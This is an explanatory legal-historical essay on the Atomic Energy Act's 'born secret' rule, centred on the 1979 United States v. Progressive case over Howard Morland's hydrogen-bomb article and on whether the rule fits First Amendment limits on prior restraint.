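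The Department of Energy usually says nothing about what outsiders publish, and it requires the same silence of people with access to Restricted Data. But officials have to break that silence when they want an author to withhold something, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with *Scientific American*. The Commission refused to tell the magazine's publisher, Gerard Piel, which details worried it. This makes sense because a list of its objections would have revealed the secrets. The Commission had the same difficulty with its own staff. In 1950 it told its scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, then withdrew the wording for fear that it implied official approval of what others were publishing.

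Piel had already seen that censorship can reveal which subjects are secret. As a journalist at *Life* during the war, he saw a censorship telegram that named the subjects to avoid, including uranium, and he treated it as a reading list. A halt in publication can be just as revealing. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing, concluded that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

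The SILEX notice disclosed no technical details, but anyone who knew the department's policy on new enrichment methods could infer from it that SILEX had shown real promise.

The risk of confirming a secret matters most with authors, whose readers cannot tell good information from bad. It mattered much less with the centrifuge companies, where the staff recorded a worry that a court might rule against them. In 1980 McCloskey asked the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true", but denied that it was a deliberate policy. McCloskey thought the threat worked because the law was unclear, and called the result "a rule of men, not of law".

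Such a threat works best on people who need something from the government. The centrifuge companies wanted permits, Brueckner wanted a patent and permission to continue, and the owners of SILEX would want licences. Each accepted restrictions that the government might not have been able to impose in court. *Scientific American* also gave way, but it had a print run to save and its author had worked at Los Alamos. A writer with no such ties could refuse, and the government would then have to let the information out or ask a judge to block publication.

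## What happened when a magazine tried to publish the H-bomb secret?

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had served in the Air Force during the Vietnam War and had taken only a few science courses at university. He had no permit, patent or security clearance that the government could take away. Within six months he had figured out in outline how a hydrogen bomb works, and in March 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine from printing his account. The lawsuit, *United States v. Progressive*, is the closest the born-secret rule has come to a full test in court.

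### How Morland found the secret

Morland read encyclopedias and the Congressional Record, interviewed officials, and toured weapons plants on visits the Department of Energy arranged. He collected published diagrams of the bomb and kept asking knowledgeable people whether the diagrams were accurate. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) quotes his sworn statement, in which he called this "a process of elimination". Once, during a talk in a University of Alabama dormitory, he asked whether anyone knew how the weapons worked, and a student gave an answer that was not quite right but contained part of the solution.

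Morland (2005) describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist, "for practical as well as moral reasons". He and his editors believed that the aura of secrecy kept ordinary people from arguing about the bomb, and that explaining the bomb would dispel it.

DeVolpi and three colleagues were physicists at Argonne, a government-funded laboratory near Chicago. They reviewed Morland's draft before the lawsuit and later gave evidence for the defence, so their book is a participants' account. They found serious errors in the draft, some plausible ideas that were new to them, and none of the measurements a weapon designer would need. Most thought publication would do no harm, but George Stanford worried that it might prompt some government to start research it would not otherwise have begun.

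Another copy of the draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He urged the editors not to print it and, when they refused, sent it to the Department of Energy.

The editors delivered the finished article to the department on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. According to the findings in Judge Robert Warren's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the department's general counsel telephoned the editors on 1 March and told them that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help them rewrite the secret passages, which made up about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it.

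The government sued on 8 March. The federal judge in Madison disqualified himself, and the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban until a judge can hold a proper hearing. He said he would want to think hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda.

### The affidavits

Warren decided the case on sworn written statements and lawyers' arguments, without cross-examination of witnesses. He rejected the American Civil Liberties Union's proposal for an independent panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions. Much of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read it, but Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could write, so they could not see the whole case against them.

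The government's strongest evidence came from weapons physicists. Jack Rosengren, a consultant, swore that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used, and that Morland's article went far beyond any other publication. Hans Bethe also gave a sworn statement for the government, although the Atomic Energy Commission had cut his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. He acknowledged technical errors in Morland's manuscript but said that its essential concepts were not in the public literature and, he believed, not known to scientists outside the weapons programmes. His Nobel Prize and his opposition to the bomb gave the statement weight, and Warren called it impressive.

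The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy added less. All three predicted serious damage, but excerpts in the magazine's own *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979) show that one official who gave evidence for the government admitted he was not trained as a scientist and relied on the other affidavits.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne, swore for the defence that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, "not within years, but within hours". The diagram accompanied an article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, called Rosengren's statements misleading and partly wrong. Unlike Postol, he had designed thermonuclear weapons, so his evidence carried particular weight.

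Other defence evidence was weaker than its volume suggested. Seven more physicists signed nearly identical statements, but at least five of them could not legally read the article. Kosta Tsipis, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, swore that the article fell far short of what a country would need to build a bomb, but conceded that it could shorten the work. The government's lawyers used that concession effectively.

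When Bethe and Kidder wrote to each other that spring, they discovered that the two sides were partly answering different questions. Kidder thought a group of foreign scientists would certainly find the relevant public articles and deduce the secret by comparing them. Bethe replied that Kidder had found the source of their disagreement, which was whether to consider the articles separately or together.

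### Can a synthesis of public facts be secret?

Warren gave his decision on 26 March. He first offered the parties mediation before a panel of weapons scientists, journalists and a senior lawyer. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction banning publication of the Restricted Data in the article until a trial. To grant such an injunction, a judge must find that the government is reasonably likely to win and will suffer irreparable harm without the ban. The judge must also consider the public interest and weigh the harm to each side.

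The government argued that information from public sources can become secret when someone draws it together. Warren accepted this, but he also said the article contained concepts he could not find in public at all. If he was right about that, he did not need the argument about synthesis. He added it because the defence had shown that at least some of the material was public. He wrote that Morland had still needed skill to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions, and gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine.

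The argument has some force, because if ten published sketches of a machine contradict one another, a reliable statement of which one is right is new information. Rosengren similarly described the public literature on the bomb as scattered pieces that applied to several different designs.

But the Taylor example also helps the defence. It shows that a capable person can work out a secret from public material, and a foreign weapons programme employs many people more capable than a journalist with a few science courses. The government's best reply was that Morland had help. He could question Americans who worked in the field more easily than a foreign team could. Morland answered that an agent with better training could have asked better questions. In a sealed affidavit, two government witnesses also alleged that someone with access to secret designs must have guided him, but the government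 never proved this and prosecuted nobody.

A synthesis is also useful only if readers believe it. A foreign scientist who found an amateur's article, with errors in it, would have had little reason to trust it over other accounts. By suing, the government gave them a reason, as its lawyers conceded in a sealed memorandum. Some of the harm that Warren set out to prevent had therefore already happened, and no injunction could undo it.

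The magazine's lawyers cited Judge Learned Hand's Espionage Act ruling that once information is public, a foreign country gains no legally relevant "advantage" from someone's "condensing and rearranging it". Warren's opinion does not discuss this ruling. If a synthesis of public information can be secret, some limit has to separate it from a textbook chapter or a review article, which also save readers time by selecting and arranging published work. Warren would presumably point to the gravity of the subject, but that answer depends on how much difference the synthesis makes.

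### A ticket past the blind alleys

Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists. But he thought the article "could possibly" let a medium-sized country move faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and that nobody noticed for about a year. He noted that twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb.

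Warren was right that a secret can be worth keeping for the delay, even if others will eventually discover it. However, he had little evidence of how long the delay would be. According to one of the government's affidavits, the existing powers had taken between two and nine years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, but such a wide range doesn't show how much of that time went on finding the idea and how much on building and testing. The small number of countries with hydrogen bombs doesn't prove that the secret held the others back, either. A country needs a working atomic bomb first, and DeVolpi and colleagues point out that for most small countries a hydrogen bomb would have had no more military value than an atomic bomb.

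In his formal findings of 28 March, Warren wrote that publication "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed to develop an H-bomb. Two findings later he wrote that it "would" irreparably harm national security, and then that it "will" cause direct and immediate damage, without giving new evidence for the stronger wording. Only later evidence could show whether publication actually helped any country, and he could not have had it.

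### Why the statute mattered

The defence relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found three differences. The Pentagon Papers were historical, and the government had shown little harm from their publication beyond possible embarrassment. The "most vital difference", he wrote, was that Congress had passed a specific law covering the hydrogen bomb.

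A law of this kind matters because it shows that elected legislators considered the danger in advance, so the court is not simply deferring to officials who dislike an article. Section 2280 also explicitly allows the government to seek an injunction. Three days before the hearing, Goodale noted in the column *Born Classified* (1979) that the government's theory did not even require a leak.

Yet Congress had never said whether "all data" included a private person's own work, the question that had troubled the Justice Department in 1965. The government told Warren that Congress had accepted the Commission's broad reading by leaving it alone. Warren did not examine the history. He held that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine, that the law was not vague as applied to this case, and that it applied to these defendants. He thereby assumed without argument that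 the law covered private work, the most disputed part of the born-secret rule.

The judge's own conclusions also make the statute less important. On 28 March he wrote that the harm would justify an injunction even if no statute authorised one. If he was right, the Act was unnecessary, and a judge could have stopped an equally dangerous article on a subject Congress had never legislated on. If he was wrong, the Act had to make up for a weakness in the evidence of harm, which raises the question of whether Congress can lower the standard the Constitution sets for a prior restraint.

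### What the editors had reason to believe

The government also had to show that the editors had the "reason to believe" that section 2274(b) requires. Editor Erwin Knoll and managing editor Samuel Day both swore that they had no such reason. Knoll was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country.

Warren answered them in one sentence of his opinion and one of his findings. He wrote that the government had shown that the defendants had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. He did not explain how the government had shown this, but his findings describe the telephone call of 1 March and the meeting of 2 March in detail. The government's complaint had argued that these official warnings gave the defendants that reason.

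Warnings of this kind are relevant evidence, but the editors had also consulted physicists, most of whom thought the article harmless. If an official warning settles the matter whatever else the author knows, the government can create the guilty state of mind just by issuing one. Such a rule would also discourage authors from checking with the department before they publish. *The Progressive* received its warning after sending in its article for checking, while a magazine that printed without asking would have had a better defence.

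Warren also changed the words of the test. The Act requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or secure an advantage, which implies a particular user. Warren asked whether the data, "if published, would injure" the country or give an advantage. His version treats publication itself as the injury, so it does not require identifying anyone who would use the article. The original wording would have been much harder to satisfy with evidence that the article might save time for an unnamed medium-sized country.

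### The disparity of risk

Warren's final argument compared the consequences of ruling wrongly for each side. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a society can correct such an error. If he wrongly allowed publication, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would end freedom of speech too. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also held that publishing the article was like publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) a government might prevent.

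Warren compares the size of the two losses but says almost nothing about how likely the larger one is. He does ask whether the choice was as stark as life against liberty, but answers that only time could tell. Suppose a nuclear war would kill a billion people. If an article raised the chance of war by one in a million, the expected toll would be a thousand deaths, and a judge would have a strong reason to stop it. If it raised the chance by one in a trillion, the expected toll would be a thousandth of one death, which would not justify censoring a magazine.

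If the argument applied to any small chance of catastrophe, it would forbid Teller's encyclopedia article, university courses in nuclear physics, and the official history of the atomic bomb project that the government published in August 1945. It would stop reporters from revealing a weakness in the country's defences, since an enemy might exploit it. It would also forbid the government's own lawsuit, because the suit confirmed that Morland was right.

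The argument also supports publishing the article. Knoll and Morland believed that secrecy made nuclear war more likely by keeping citizens out of the debate. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that a public debate in 1949 might have delayed the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and made room for a treaty against it. One can doubt this, but there is some chance they are right. If any chance of annihilation is decisive, a court must both forbid the article and require its publication. The court can resolve this conflict only by estimating which risk is larger, and by how much.

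Warren's reasoning is better as an argument for a brief pause. A judge who has to act before the facts are clear has good reason to avoid an irreversible mistake, and a monthly magazine loses little by waiting two weeks. *The New York Times* at first called a short restraint "a tolerable price" in an editorial on 11 March, but by 25 March it had turned against the government. The pause lasted six months, and the longer it went on, the more the government needed evidence of how much difference the article would make.

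In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart had written that publication must "surely" result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage before a court could block it. That standard ruled out blocking publication over a small chance of catastrophe. Warren cited Stewart but replaced "surely" with the "likelihood" of such injury. On appeal, *The New York Times* and other newspapers accused him of misquoting the test.

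### Reports on an open shelf

While the injunction was in force, the defence found far more damaging evidence that the secret was already public. The weapons document that Dmitri Rotow had copied at the public library in Los Alamos was a progress report from 1956. It and a similar report from 1958 had been on the open shelves for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. On 11 June the government agreed in writing that the 1958 report revealed all three concepts that government officials had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Gerald Marsh, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that the 1956 report contained everything accurate in Morland's article and went far beyond it. The government disagreed, saying that some of Morland's concepts were missing from the report or less clear there.

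The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused on 15 June. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain. He wrote that whether foreign scientists or spies had read them was "a matter of conjecture". The government was supposed to carry a heavy burden of proof, yet the uncertainty counted against the magazine. DeVolpi swore that foreigners attending a meeting in the library building could easily have walked in and copied the reports.

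The defence also produced recent articles from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine. Warren called them speculative and relied on an appeals court ruling that readers treat reports from unofficial sources as unreliable. He also acknowledged that two of the three concepts might already have been public in March. The remaining secret was therefore the third concept and Morland's accurate description of all three together.

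This ruling leaves almost nothing that could count as public, because it excludes unofficial sources as untrustworthy and official sources released in error. Morland's article was also unofficial, so if readers cannot trust such sources, it was much less dangerous than Warren believed. Warren replied that Morland was specific and the newspapers were vague. But a specific claim can be wrong, and before the lawsuit a foreign reader had no way to know that Morland's was largely right.

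### The Hansen letter

The magazine appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. That court and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the appeal, and a three-judge panel did not hear it until mid-September. By then the government had added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. Much of the press, cautious in March, now backed *The Progressive*.

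Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified. In late August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy with his own design and complained that prominent scientists had disclosed weapons secrets without facing prosecution. He had not seen Morland's article. The department classified his letter and obtained a restraining order to stop *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it. On 16 September *The Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s home city, printed the letter. The *Chicago Tribune* had already told the government that it planned to publish parts of the letter.

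The government dropped its case the next day, saying that the Hansen letter had made the secret public. Warren's reasoning in June implied that a hobbyist's letter should not count as public disclosure. But officials had classified this letter and gone to court over it, which showed any foreign reader that they took it seriously. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that the government also welcomed the chance to drop the case before the appeals court could reject its born-secret reading of the Act. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, but the timing fits, because the judges had just heard the appeal and the library reports had badly weakened the government's position.

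The restraint had lasted from 9 March to 17 September 1979. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue, and a month later it printed corrections based partly on information revealed by the lawsuit. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

### The precedent

The Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October in a one-word entry. The appeals judges never decided whether the Act covers private work, whether a synthesis can be secret, or whether Warren was right about the evidence. Warren never held a trial, so the only ruling left is his district court opinion about what the government would probably have proved. Other courts can follow that opinion but are not bound by it.

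Government lawyers can still cite the case, because a federal judge read the Act to cover a journalist with no access to secrets and stopped him from publishing for half a year. Publishers' lawyers can answer that the government abandoned the case as soon as its theory faced review. Anthony Lewis, a columnist for *The New York Times*, wrote on 20 September that the fact of the restraint would remain "a dangerous precedent" for other administrations and other courts.

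The Department of Energy has not been eager to try to block publication again. When the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a memoir in 2015 about his work on the first hydrogen bomb, the department's reviewers asked him to make changes. History News Network reported that they did not try to compel him or interfere with publication, and the book came out.

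## Is the rule compatible with the First Amendment?

No appeals court has answered this question, so the best guide is the Supreme Court's tests for other kinds of speech. Under those tests, the full born-secret rule would probably fail if applied to a private author who used public sources, but a much narrower rule about weapon design might survive.

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech, or of the press". It protects authors more strongly against orders that stop publication than against punishment afterwards. The Act authorizes both, through injunctions under section 2280 and criminal penalties under section 2274.

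### Stopping publication

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a free press means no "previous restraints upon publications", although the state may punish harmful writing after publication. The Supreme Court first enforced this idea in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (Oakes, 1982) traces it from Blackstone to the *Progressive* case. James Oakes was not a neutral historian, since he was a federal appeals judge who had voted for *The New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case.

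In *Near*, the Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges shut down newspapers they considered "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that in wartime a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, but the national security exception grew out of it.

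Judge Warren applied this exception to the hydrogen bomb article in peacetime. The comparison with troopships is loose. An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship that week, but a weapon design does harm only if a foreign government believes it, builds the weapon over several years, and then uses it or threatens to.

The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), is the main authority on how much harm the government must prove. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, in a short unsigned opinion that held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden". Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion, so lawyers have to piece the test together from those opinions.

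Justices Black and Douglas came close to rejecting all injunctions against publication. Justice Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something as grave as the loss of a troopship at sea. He considered information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust", but said the government had not even alleged that publication would cause one. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, required that disclosure "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Courts and scholars usually quote Stewart's test.

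White added that the government had failed "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Justice Marshall also relied on the lack of a statute, since Congress had twice refused to pass one. The three dissenters would have deferred to the President much more. Justice Harlan thought a judge should check only that the subject fell within the President's foreign affairs powers and that the head of the department had personally decided that disclosure would cause irreparable harm. If White and Marshall had accepted a suitable statute, they and the dissenters would have made a majority of five. This is why the government's lawyers relied so heavily on the Atomic Energy Act in 1979.

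Scholars still expect courts to use the Stewart test. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a scheme for classifying AI research with the Act as its precedent. They favour strong controls on dangerous AI, but conclude that such a scheme would be a "classic prior restraint", lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a judge's order that kept newspapers from reporting a murder suspect's confessions before trial. But Chief Justice Burger's opinion used a looser test than Stewart's, a formula of Judge Learned Hand's that weighs "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability". Under Stewart's test the government loses if the harm is merely possible, but under Hand's formula it can win if the harm is terrible enough, even when the probability is low. This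 difference matters most for a hydrogen bomb. Oakes warned that when the possible disaster is a nuclear war, courts using such reasoning will "invariably err on the side of restraining publication".

Burger also asked whether the order could achieve its purpose, given how news spreads. That question would have weakened the government's case in 1979, because the injunction bound *The Progressive* but left *The Madison Press Connection* free to print the Hansen letter.

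### Punishing publication

The prior restraint cases would not apply directly if the government prosecuted an author after publication. Section 2274 singles out speech by its subject, so a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet* describes strict scrutiny as the general test for laws that regulate protected political speech. Under this test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Keeping hydrogen bombs from spreading is undoubtedly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether the Act restricts too much speech.

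The government rarely wins under so strict a test, but it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government lists as terrorist organisations. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid even this peaceful help. It gave considerable weight to the view of Congress and the executive that any support would strengthen a violent group.

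Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) is the best modern precedent for the Atomic Energy Act's defenders, but it has limits. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the law at issue covered only speech to, or in coordination with, foreign groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations. Americans could still say whatever they liked about those groups independently. An engineer who coached a foreign weapons programme would be in much the same position as someone training a terrorist group, even if every fact came from a library. An author who published to the whole world, without contacting any foreign government, would be closer to the independent speakers, whom the law did not restrict. The case also concerned a criminal penalty, not an injunction.

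### People who signed nothing

Courts have been far more willing to let the government censor its own former employees. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee who had signed secrecy agreements, planned a book about the agency. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that made him submit his manuscript for review. The agency first objected to 339 passages and later cut the number to 168. The trial judge found that it had proved only 26 of them to be classified. The appeals court said the judge had demanded too much proof, and that Marchetti had "effectively relinquished" his First Amendment rights by signing the agreements. The publisher brought out the book without the 168 passages.

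The Supreme Court went further in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without first submitting it to the agency for review. The government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still took all his profits and ordered him to submit future work, because he had broken his agreement. It treated the rule against prior restraints as not applying.

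Morland and his editors had signed no secrecy agreement, and neither has a student who works from library books. This is a large part of the case against the born-secret rule. An employee who signs one gets a job and access to secrets in exchange for a promise to keep quiet about what they learn at work. On the government's reading, the Act imposes a similar duty on people who made no such promise and received nothing from the government. The no-cost contracts that the Atomic Energy Commission offered to companies were valuable partly because a signed agreement gave the government a much stronger position under the First Amendment than the statute did.

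Oakes read too much into *Snepp* when he feared that it had weakened this protection, and that a government finding of probable harm might now be enough to block a book even without a contract. The opinion suggested that without the agreement the CIA would have had to seek an injunction, and it did not discuss what the agency would then have to prove.

Courts have also limited the Espionage Act to information that the government has "closely held", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*. That limit mostly excludes outsiders' own work. Neither the Espionage Act nor the Atomic Energy Act contains those words, but a judge who wanted to avoid the constitutional question could read a similar limit into section 2274, which would then mostly not cover private research. Such a ruling would leave the Atomic Energy Act in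 force but end the born-secret rule for private authors.

### Trivial facts and published ones

The magazine's lawyers also attacked the Act for overbreadth. Under this doctrine, a court can strike down a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the person in court said something that a narrower law could forbid. In their brief, quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, they argued that Congress had chosen "the most drastic means" of protecting atomic secrets, because the Act's definition of Restricted Data covers everything on its subjects "regardless of its origin or general availability". In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine called the secrecy provision "astonishingly broad and vague and sweeping".

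The definition does cover a great deal of harmless speech. It includes all data on using nuclear material to produce energy, so an engineer's new idea for a more efficient power station is Restricted Data from the start unless officials have already declassified that area. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told a congressional committee in 1957 that outsiders dared publish only "what they know to be stale". The Commission's general manager had partly answered this objection the year before, when he said that new information on a subject was not born secret once the Commission had released that subject. Kenyon himself said the Commission was by then releasing data "by the shovelful", so the objection has less practical force than it had in the 1950s. But officials decide which subjects to release, and the statute is as broad as ever.

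The government's position is harder to defend when the facts are already published. In 1979 it told Warren that an author could be barred from publishing information that was in the public domain, or even information that officials had declassified, depending on what practical difference the new disclosure would make. The claim about declassified information is hard to reconcile with the statute, which explicitly excludes declassified data from its definition of Restricted Data. The position also leaves authors with no safe source. If neither an encyclopedia article nor an official release is enough protection, nobody can know in advance which combination of lawful sources will produce an illegal article.

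The government supported its position with cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request official records. In one, a researcher on the assassination of Martin Luther King said he could already work out the names that officials had deleted from the files. The judge held that an expert's ability to piece the names together did not make them public. These cases are weak support for an injunction, because a ruling that the government may keep a document in its own files does little to show that it may silence someone who has worked out the contents.

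### Notice and delay

A criminal law must also give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. The magazine argued that the Act fails to do so because readers cannot tell what officials have declassified. Warren ruled that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case". His ruling on vagueness makes sense, because an article on how a hydrogen bomb works clearly concerned "atomic weapons", and the department had telephoned the editors to tell them its view. In *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court likewise held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague for others.

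It makes much less sense for overbreadth, which depends on how a law affects people outside the case. To answer the magazine's argument, Warren needed to consider the engineer with the power station and the student with the library books, but his opinion mentions neither.

The system's delay is another problem. The Supreme Court has sometimes let officials review speech in advance, but only under tight procedural rules. In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), a public theatre in Chattanooga had refused to host the musical *Hair*. The Court ruled against the theatre's board because a censor must carry the burden of proof and obtain a prompt decision from a judge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information is secret until officials release it, and the Act sets no deadline for them to decide.

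The government can reasonably reply that the Act does not require private authors to submit their work for review. They can publish without asking, and the government has to take any objection to a judge, where it formally bears the burden. But an author who guesses wrong risks ten years in prison, so most people would ask first or drop the subject.

### The case for the rule

Defenders of the rule argue that it does little harm to democracy because of the kind of information it restricts. Warren found "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. A writer can argue that secrecy is useless, or that the country has too many weapons, without explaining how the weapons work.

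The editors answered that the details were part of their argument. They claimed that a determined amateur could find the secret, and the most convincing way to prove it was to print what Morland had found. This argument has some merit, though they could have shown the article to independent experts and published the experts' opinion. That would have been weaker evidence but would have made most of the political point.

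The government went much further on appeal, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, which would leave medical textbooks and engineering manuals unprotected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued the opposite in a court brief about files for making guns (EFF 2015). It is hard to see how a court could accept the government's argument without badly damaging science.

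Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes a more careful version of the government's argument. *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (Volokh, 2004) examines speech that gives people information they can use to commit crimes, and notes that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided how far the First Amendment protects it. Volokh's rule would protect most such speech. According to *Recommended Reading* from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, he makes exceptions for speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for crime, speech with almost no lawful use, and speech that facilitates "extraordinarily serious harms, such as nuclear or biological attacks".

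The last exception would apply even to speech that is also valuable for lawful purposes, according to a passage from Volokh's draft that a reader quoted on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2005). It would not require a government contract or a war. Volokh generally favours strong protection for speech, but he would let the government restrict some nuclear information. His proposal is not law, and it would not justify the whole born-secret rule, since most data on nuclear power could not help anyone carry out a nuclear attack. Whether it would cover Morland's article is also debatable, because even Warren thought the article would at most save time for a country that already had a large industry.

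An essay excerpted on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), derives a similar limit from the case law. It argues that in all but one of the relevant Supreme Court cases on speech crimes, the speech had caused serious social harm or had an obvious potential to cause it, and that courts should require this for every speech crime. Publishing a design secret might meet that standard, but publishing a fact from an encyclopedia would not.

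### What Congress decided

The government's lawyers argued in 1979 that Congress had already weighed the danger, and that its finding was "entitled to judicial deference". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, calls the 1946 and 1954 Acts the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. That rarity helps the government's case, because Congress has treated nuclear weapons as uniquely dangerous and has not claimed a general power over ideas, but it also helps the rule's opponents, because the courts have almost no experience with such a law. The most similar law, the Invention Secrecy Act, had never been tested in court under the First Amendment when the House committee reported in 1980.

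The magazine replied that the Act did not meet Justice White's condition, because it was neither express nor limited. Section 2274 forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data, but never mentions publishing. Before the lawsuit, the only reported cases under that section had involved espionage. The legal scholars Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt had searched the legislative history in 1973 and found nothing on whether a publication counts as communication to a person who will harm the United States. But they also thought that similar wording in the Espionage Act had to include publishing for that act to work at all, so Warren's reading of "communicates" was reasonable. The breadth of the definition of Restricted Data is a better reason to doubt that the Act is "appropriately limited".

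How much a court should defer to Congress depends on which case it follows. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), state law had made it a crime for a newspaper to report on a confidential inquiry into a judge's conduct. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper and said that a court must make "its own inquiry into the imminence and magnitude of the danger". *Humanitarian Law Project* was far more deferential, though that case concerned foreign affairs. A court that followed *Landmark* would want evidence that this particular article was dangerous, which Congress could not have supplied in 1946 or 1954.

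### Does "reason to believe" save the Act?

The defenders' best answer to the charge of overbreadth is that the crime is narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. The definition covers "all data" on its subjects, but section 2274 punishes a disclosure only if the speaker intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way. An engineer who publishes a better design for a power station usually meets neither condition.

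The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a spy case under the Espionage Act. The defendants argued that the phrase "national defense" was too vague. The Court answered that the law also required intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign country, so a defendant had to have acted in bad faith. Prosecutors still use the case. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they cited it in 2006 against two men accused of conspiring to pass defence information to foreign officials and the press.

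If "reason to believe" means bad faith in section 2274 as well, the Act becomes much easier to defend but nearly useless against a publisher like Erwin Knoll, who swore that his article would benefit the country. In 1979 the government argued for a much weaker reading, denying that it had to show that anyone would in fact use Morland's information against the United States. Warren apparently treated the official warnings as enough to establish reason to believe. On that reading the clause hardly narrows the Act. The government therefore cannot easily defend the Act as narrow while also using it to stop well-meaning authors.

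### Versions that might survive

People have proposed narrower rules since the 1950s. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City Bar Association suggested that atomic data should be "born free", except for categories Congress named, such as weapons, and data the Commission specifically found dangerous. A panel that reported to Congress in 1956 wanted to limit the born-secret rule to nuclear weapons. The Commission objected that this would let the military decide which reactor technology stayed secret. An early version of the 1954 Act would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials renewed it, but Congress dropped that clause.

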